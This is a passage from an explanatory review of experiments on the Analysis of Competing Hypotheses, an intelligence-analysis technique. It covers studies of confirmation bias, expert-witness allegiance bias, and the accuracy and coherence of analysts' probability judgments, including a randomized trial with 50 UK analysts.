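Mandeep Dhami, a psychologist at Middlesex University, led two experiments, published in 2024, on whether people rely on supporting evidence alone. In the first, 161 students and staff at a British university played a senior analyst who receives a junior colleague's ratings of 12 items against two hypotheses. They only had to decide which hypothesis was more likely.

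The researchers chose the ratings so that the answer would reveal the participant's strategy. Counting a strong rating as two points and an ordinary one as one, the totals were:

| | Points in favour | Points against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Hypothesis B | 6 | 4 | +2 |

A person who counts only the supporting evidence picks A, but one who weighs both kinds, or counts only the contrary evidence as ACH recommends, picks B.

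One group saw the ratings in ACH's usual layout, with hypotheses in columns. Another saw them with hypotheses in rows, and a third read the same kind of information as a paragraph about each hypothesis. Hypothesis A was chosen by 62% of the people with the ACH layout, 67% of those with text and only 39% of those with hypotheses in rows. The layout had no effect on whether people changed their minds after learning that some sources were less credible. Among those who had first chosen the expected hypothesis, between 75% and 78% of each group did so.

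Dhami's team suggests that rows help because people can read along a line and consider one hypothesis at a time. But the paragraphs also presented one hypothesis at a time, and people who read them relied on supporting evidence most. Perhaps people need both a table and a convenient direction to read it in. The study's printed materials also differ slightly between versions, with B having 7 points in favour and 5 against in the row and text versions. This difference doesn't change the answer each strategy leads to, and it can't explain why rows did better than text.

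The experiment tested only the layout of the matrix. Nobody told the participants to look for contrary evidence, and they didn't have to list hypotheses or rate any items themselves. They did only step 5 of ACH, the comparison of completed columns. Turning the table might help with that step but make the ratings in step 3 harder.

The measure also differs from the usual idea of confirmation bias, in which people protect a belief they already hold. Participants had no favourite when they began, and someone who chose A may have counted the supporting evidence for both hypotheses quite fairly but made the mistake of ignoring the contrary evidence.

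In the second experiment, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets worked through a larger set of the same puzzles, which could also distinguish people who balanced the evidence from those who looked only at the contrary items. About 66% balanced supporting and contrary evidence, 19% used only supporting evidence and 15% used only contrary evidence. The last group, who were following ACH's rule for ranking hypotheses, did worst when the researchers added information about credibility. Only three of the nine people in it changed their answer as they should have, compared with 98% of those who balanced the evidence, though nine people is a small group to judge from.

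All 62 people in the Dutch group received a completed matrix in the ACH layout, and there was no control group. The results therefore can't show how analysts reason when they start with reports and no matrix. They suggest that the layout matters less than who is reading it, since far more of the British students relied on supporting evidence alone with the same layout. The Dutch group also did much better on a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers, averaging 2.3 correct, against 0.5 for the British group.

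### Experts hired by one side

In a 2026 experiment, Otzipka and Volbert studied adversarial allegiance, the tendency of expert witnesses to favour whoever hired them. The 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how German experts assess whether a witness is credible. Each read a letter from the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer, and then the same ambiguous file about suspected child sexual abuse. The letters from the defence and the alleged victim's lawyer each argued for that side's view of the case.

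About half the participants then used ACH to compare three hypotheses: the account was true, the witness was lying, or other people's suggestions had shaped the account. The rest followed normal German practice, which since a 1999 Federal Court of Justice ruling has required experts to consider alternative explanations and try to reject them. The study therefore compared ACH with a looser procedure based on much the same idea.

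Ratings of the witness's credibility did not differ significantly according to who had hired the participant, or between the two procedures. But the researchers also asked participants which items had influenced them most, and scored the selection from −1 (everything favoured the defence) to +1 (everything favoured the alleged victim). Here there was some sign of bias:

| Hired by | Standard procedure | ACH |
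|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyer | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defence | −0.80 | −0.94 |

Participants hired by the defence chose more evidence for the defence than those hired by the victim's lawyer, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). ACH did not reduce the gap. It was slightly wider with ACH (0.23) than without it (0.14), but that increase could easily be chance.

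The scores are hard to compare closely. Of the 31 people who used ACH for the defence, 26 had the lowest possible score, so the scale could show almost no further bias. Also, when deciding which side an item favoured, the coders could consult the ACH users' matrices, but for everyone else they had only the wording of the items. With 159 participants, the researchers had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit.

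Otzipka and Volbert describe earlier experiments in which Melanie Sauerland and colleagues tested other remedies for the allegiance bias. Telling participants to consider information on both sides did not remove it, and neither did giving them three alternative scenarios.

### Was there any bias to remove?

When ACH makes no difference, it may have failed to remove the bias, or the participants may have had little bias to remove. Both experiments with law students fit the second explanation. Few of the students were protecting a favourite hypothesis, so the results are not evidence that ACH would fail with people who were. The experienced analysts in the battleship experiment may have had little bias too, since their correlation was only 0.18 without ACH. A randomized trial with 50 UK analysts, described in the next section, also found little sign of confirmation bias.

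The results from the mock expert witnesses are better evidence that ACH fails to remove a bias, because the participants showed bias in their choice of evidence and ACH didn't reduce it. The results from the battleship participants as a whole are much weaker evidence of the same failure. Both groups had to interpret the evidence themselves, and Whitesmith's finding about biased scoring suggests why a matrix might not have helped them.

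Analysts did show the bias in a 1989 experiment described by Cheikes and colleagues. Martin Tolcott and colleagues asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts to predict an enemy's route of attack. After committing themselves to an answer, the analysts received 45 reports that, taken together, supported the two likeliest routes equally. Their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised the contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deception. The Dutch analysts had no earlier answer to defend, and somebody else had already rated their evidence. Because their puzzles left out the conditions under which the Army analysts went wrong, their results don't show that analysts rarely have the bias.

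## Does the method make judgments more accurate or more consistent?

An analyst can avoid confirmation bias and still be wrong, so Heuer's claim that ACH improves the odds of a right answer has to be tested separately. Some researchers have measured accuracy by setting problems with known answers. Others have measured coherence, which is how well a person's probability judgments agree with each other. If hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, their probabilities should sum to 100%. If the probabilities sum to 150%, there must be a mistake even if nobody knows the true answer, but probabilities that sum to 100% can also be wrong.

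### Early results

In January 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant, published a test of structured methods on analysts at the intelligence centres that serve US military commands. He concluded that analysts should use such methods more, and the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, later publicised his paper as support for ACH. However, Artner, Girven and Bruce note in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of his two experiments and had little effect in the other.

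Drew Brasfield tested ACH on forecasting in 2009 for a thesis at Mercyhurst, a Pennsylvania college that trains intelligence analysts. People who used ACH showed significantly less bias than the control group. Their forecasts were also slightly more accurate, but that difference was not significant.

A later experiment had a worse result for ACH. Sources and Methods' *Reduce Bias In Analysis* (2014), a post on a blog about intelligence analysis, describes how 115 intelligence students spent about an hour researching the coming presidential election in Honduras and then forecast the winner:

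| Method | Students | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No ACH | 28 | 79% |
| ACH, after 20 minutes' training in weighting evidence | 27 | 65% |
| ACH without weights | 30 | 53% |
| ACH with weights but no extra training | 30 | 45% |

Only the gap between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. The students with the worst forecasts showed the least confirmation bias on a separate test, so reducing the bias didn't make them more accurate.

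However, all 115 students forecast the same election. ACH may have made them worse forecasters, or it may just have made them doubt a favourite who happened to win. Researchers would need forecasts of many elections to tell which.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The best test of accuracy so far is a randomized trial of 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how the analysts worked, and a companion paper covers their probability judgments. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them received half a day of ACH training from the organisation's own instructors and then had to use the method. The others could work however they liked and were trained afterwards.

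The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as the man's age, language and clothing. For each clue, they also knew what percentage of each tribe it fitted. The story included a truth serum, so nobody had to wonder whether the man was lying. Bayes' theorem gives the following answers if the clues are independent given the tribe:

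| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after all 12 clues |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH correctly chose Conda as the most likely tribe, as did 8 of the 24 in the control group who gave an answer. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so neither group did well.

Everyone also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. The researchers measured how far each probability was from the Bayesian answer and averaged the four differences. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it (p = 0.14), while random numbers would have given an average error of 0.33. The four probabilities summed to 177% on average with ACH and 154% without it (p = 0.13).

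Both differences favour the control group but are inconclusive. With 25 people in each group, the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it. The trial therefore can't show that ACH made the analysts less accurate, but a large improvement on this task is unlikely.

The high totals may be due to the unpacking effect, people's tendency to assign a higher total probability when possibilities are split into more specific ones. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities summed to nearly 100% in both groups. The total rose when those two possibilities were split into four tribes. ACH asks analysts to list many hypotheses and score each in its own column, but the matrix doesn't show that the hypotheses'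 probabilities must sum to 100%.

### How the analysts worked

Dhami and her colleagues also coded what the analysts wrote down. Some controls wrote too little to code on every measure, which is why their totals vary:

| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
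| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was to changes | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only contrary evidence | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Applied their rating rule consistently to every clue | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Neglecting the base rates made judgments less accurate here. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the clues alone favour Acanda and Conda about equally, so an analyst needed the shares to separate them. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the population shares would have had an error of about 0.095, less than half that of either group. ACH has no step for base rates, which may explain why so few of its users took them into account.

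Only five of the ACH users followed the rule of counting only contrary evidence, although they had all just learned it. Nineteen combined supporting and contrary evidence, as did most of the controls. The trial therefore tests ACH as trained analysts use it, but it is a poor test of Heuer's counting rule. Breaking the rule may even have improved the analysts' judgments.

The results for ACH are worse on consistency than on accuracy. Nine of the 25 people who used it reached a conclusion that didn't match their own ratings. Heuer lets analysts overrule the matrix, but unless they then revise it, a colleague who follows the audit trail will find reasons that did not lead to the conclusion.

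However, the comparison is slightly unfair to the ACH group, because the researchers could score only the 16 controls who had used some kind of rating rule, and those controls had written down less that their judgments could contradict. The control group's work also had some structure. Their instructions were to consider the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic items and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Sixteen of them drew a matrix without being told to, 14 with the hypotheses in columns as in ACH.

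The strongest result in ACH's favour is that analysts who used it were better at judging the diagnosticity of clues. Every analyst rated how useful each clue was, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much the clue actually improved the chance of naming the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. The analysts using ACH seem to have learned which clues mattered by rating each one against all four tribes, as step 3 requires.

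That knowledge did not improve their final judgments. Controls who rated the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but ACH users showed almost no such link. The researchers suggest that ACH helps analysts judge the evidence but gives them a poor way to combine it. Their explanation fits the weaknesses of the inconsistency score. However, they hadn't predicted the result, and nobody has yet replicated it.

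### Judgments before and after ACH

In another experiment, in 2020, Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin had people playing analysts judge the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that the participants' judgments became less coherent. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a control group. However, averages of several people's judgments were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew as the researchers averaged more people. ACH users in this experiment also treated perfectly correlated clues as independent.

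One possible reason for the growing gap is that averaging cancels mistakes only when people make different ones. If a procedure pushes everyone's answers in the same wrong direction, adding more people won't correct the error.

### Uncertain sources

The graffiti experiment used evidence that looked more like real intelligence reports. Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave each six versions of the graffiti case. Participants first said what probability they attached to terms such as "likely" and "completely reliable", so the researchers could apply Bayes' theorem to each person's numbers. The experiment measured coherence rather than accuracy because the cases had no true answers.

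ACH made no significant difference on most measures. Across both groups, participants recommended the hypothesis they had rated more probable in 74% of cases, and favoured the hypothesis that Bayes' theorem supported in 65%. The probabilities they gave to "gang member" and "street artist" summed to between 113% and 121% on average, depending on how strong the evidence was.

Both groups were also much too cautious. After the researchers rescaled each pair of probabilities to sum to 100%, the answers were on average 13 percentage points away from 50%. The answers should have been 33 points away, based on the participants' own reading of the evidence.

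The six cases were three mirror-image pairs, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users' answers were off from this by an average of 22 percentage points, against 18 for the controls (p = 0.051). The difference is small and only borderline significant, but structured techniques are supposed to make analysts more consistent, and there was no sign that ACH did.

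ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. If a participant thought an informant was right half the time, the informant's claim should have counted equally for both hypotheses. On average, such claims still had about 32% as much effect on the matrix as claims from a perfectly reliable source. Three worthless informants could therefore nearly cancel out one perfect one. The controls didn't rate individual items, so it's unknown whether they made the same mistake.

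### Objections to the experiments

Some reviewers have been more favourable. In 2017 Stephen Coulthart, who studies intelligence analysis, reviewed 12 structured techniques and judged ACH effective, with a highly credible evidence base. That was generous, because the trial with 50 analysts had not yet appeared and the most encouraging experiment then available had found a benefit by comparing a group of seven novices with a group of five. Coulthart's dissertation on 12 core techniques, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, more cautiously calls its evaluation "a modest attempt".

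In a 2009 lecture to a committee of the US National Academies, Heuer argued that it is hard to say whether a probability estimate was accurate, and that researchers should judge the quality of the analysis instead. This is a good objection to the Honduras experiment, since a sensible forecast can turn out wrong. It doesn't apply to the tribes study, because the researchers compared the analysts' probabilities with calculated ones rather than a single outcome.

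An American university team measured quality of reasoning in an online experiment published in 2021. Participants, all US residents with degrees, used no technique, a technique with a fixed order of steps, or a flexible one called TRACE. Those using TRACE reasoned better than both of the other groups, but the team had designed TRACE itself. Unlike ACH, the fixed-order technique had no matrix and used supporting evidence to rank the hypotheses. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that a set sequence of steps helps, but provides little evidence about ACH in particular.

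Defenders of ACH can also object that real intelligence work is nothing like the tribe problem, which supplied all the hypotheses and exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, because the evidence can be ambiguous, missing or deliberately misleading. They see no reason why ACH should help with them if it fails on an easy problem.

Their reply is convincing for the later steps, because an analyst who can't combine 12 exact percentages is unlikely to do better with 12 vague reports. It is less convincing for the steps meant for messy problems. Participants in the tribe problem had no chance to think of a neglected hypothesis, notice that an expected report was missing or catch a deception, and Heuer designed ACH largely for those purposes. The graffiti cases had more realistic sources, but they also supplied both hypotheses and had only three items of evidence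 each.

Half a day of training may also be too little, but it was what the organisation normally gave, so the trial is a fair test of what the analysts were learning. More instruction might not make people follow the method. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. The UK's own handbook also departs from Heuer by having analysts add up their likelihood scores, which counts supporting evidence.

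ACH might help teams even if it doesn't improve one person's answer, but researchers have barely tested this. Most of the experiments had people working alone, and the CACHE study had no comparison group.

### What published intelligence shows

Artner and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, looked at what analysts actually produce. In a pilot study, they read 63 intelligence documents from 2013 and 2014 and found signs of structured techniques in 18:

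| Source | Documents | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues | 20 | 8 |

Most of the 18 used alternative scenarios, and Artner and colleagues do not list ACH among the techniques used in any of them. Analysts may have used ACH without mentioning it, but the researchers thought unreported use of structured techniques was unlikely in most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all of those included a note on how the analysts had done the research.

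The documents that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, as one would expect when the technique consists of writing several scenarios. The researchers did not check whether the documents were accurate. None of the agencies they asked routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Many analysts told them that the techniques took too long, especially for work with short deadlines.

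### Rescaling and averaging the answers

Researchers in the tribe trial also tried to improve the analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. The simplest correction was to make each person's four probabilities sum to 100%. If an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for a total of 120%, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. This cut the average error across all 50 analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the ACH users and the controls, so the ACH group's larger error came mostly from probabilities that were too high overall.

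Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts lowered the error to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts, and an intelligence agency could more easily use three analysts than 50.

These reductions in error overstate how much the analysts knew. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe a 25% probability would have had an error of about 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's even after the correction. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and when the researchers averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount.

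The ranking of the tribes is a better sign of whether the analysts knew anything. Subtracting the same amount from every probability leaves their order unchanged, so the correction couldn't help an analyst who had favoured the wrong tribe. Averaging can change the order, and the ranking steadily improved as the researchers combined more analysts' judgments, but not when they combined random numbers.
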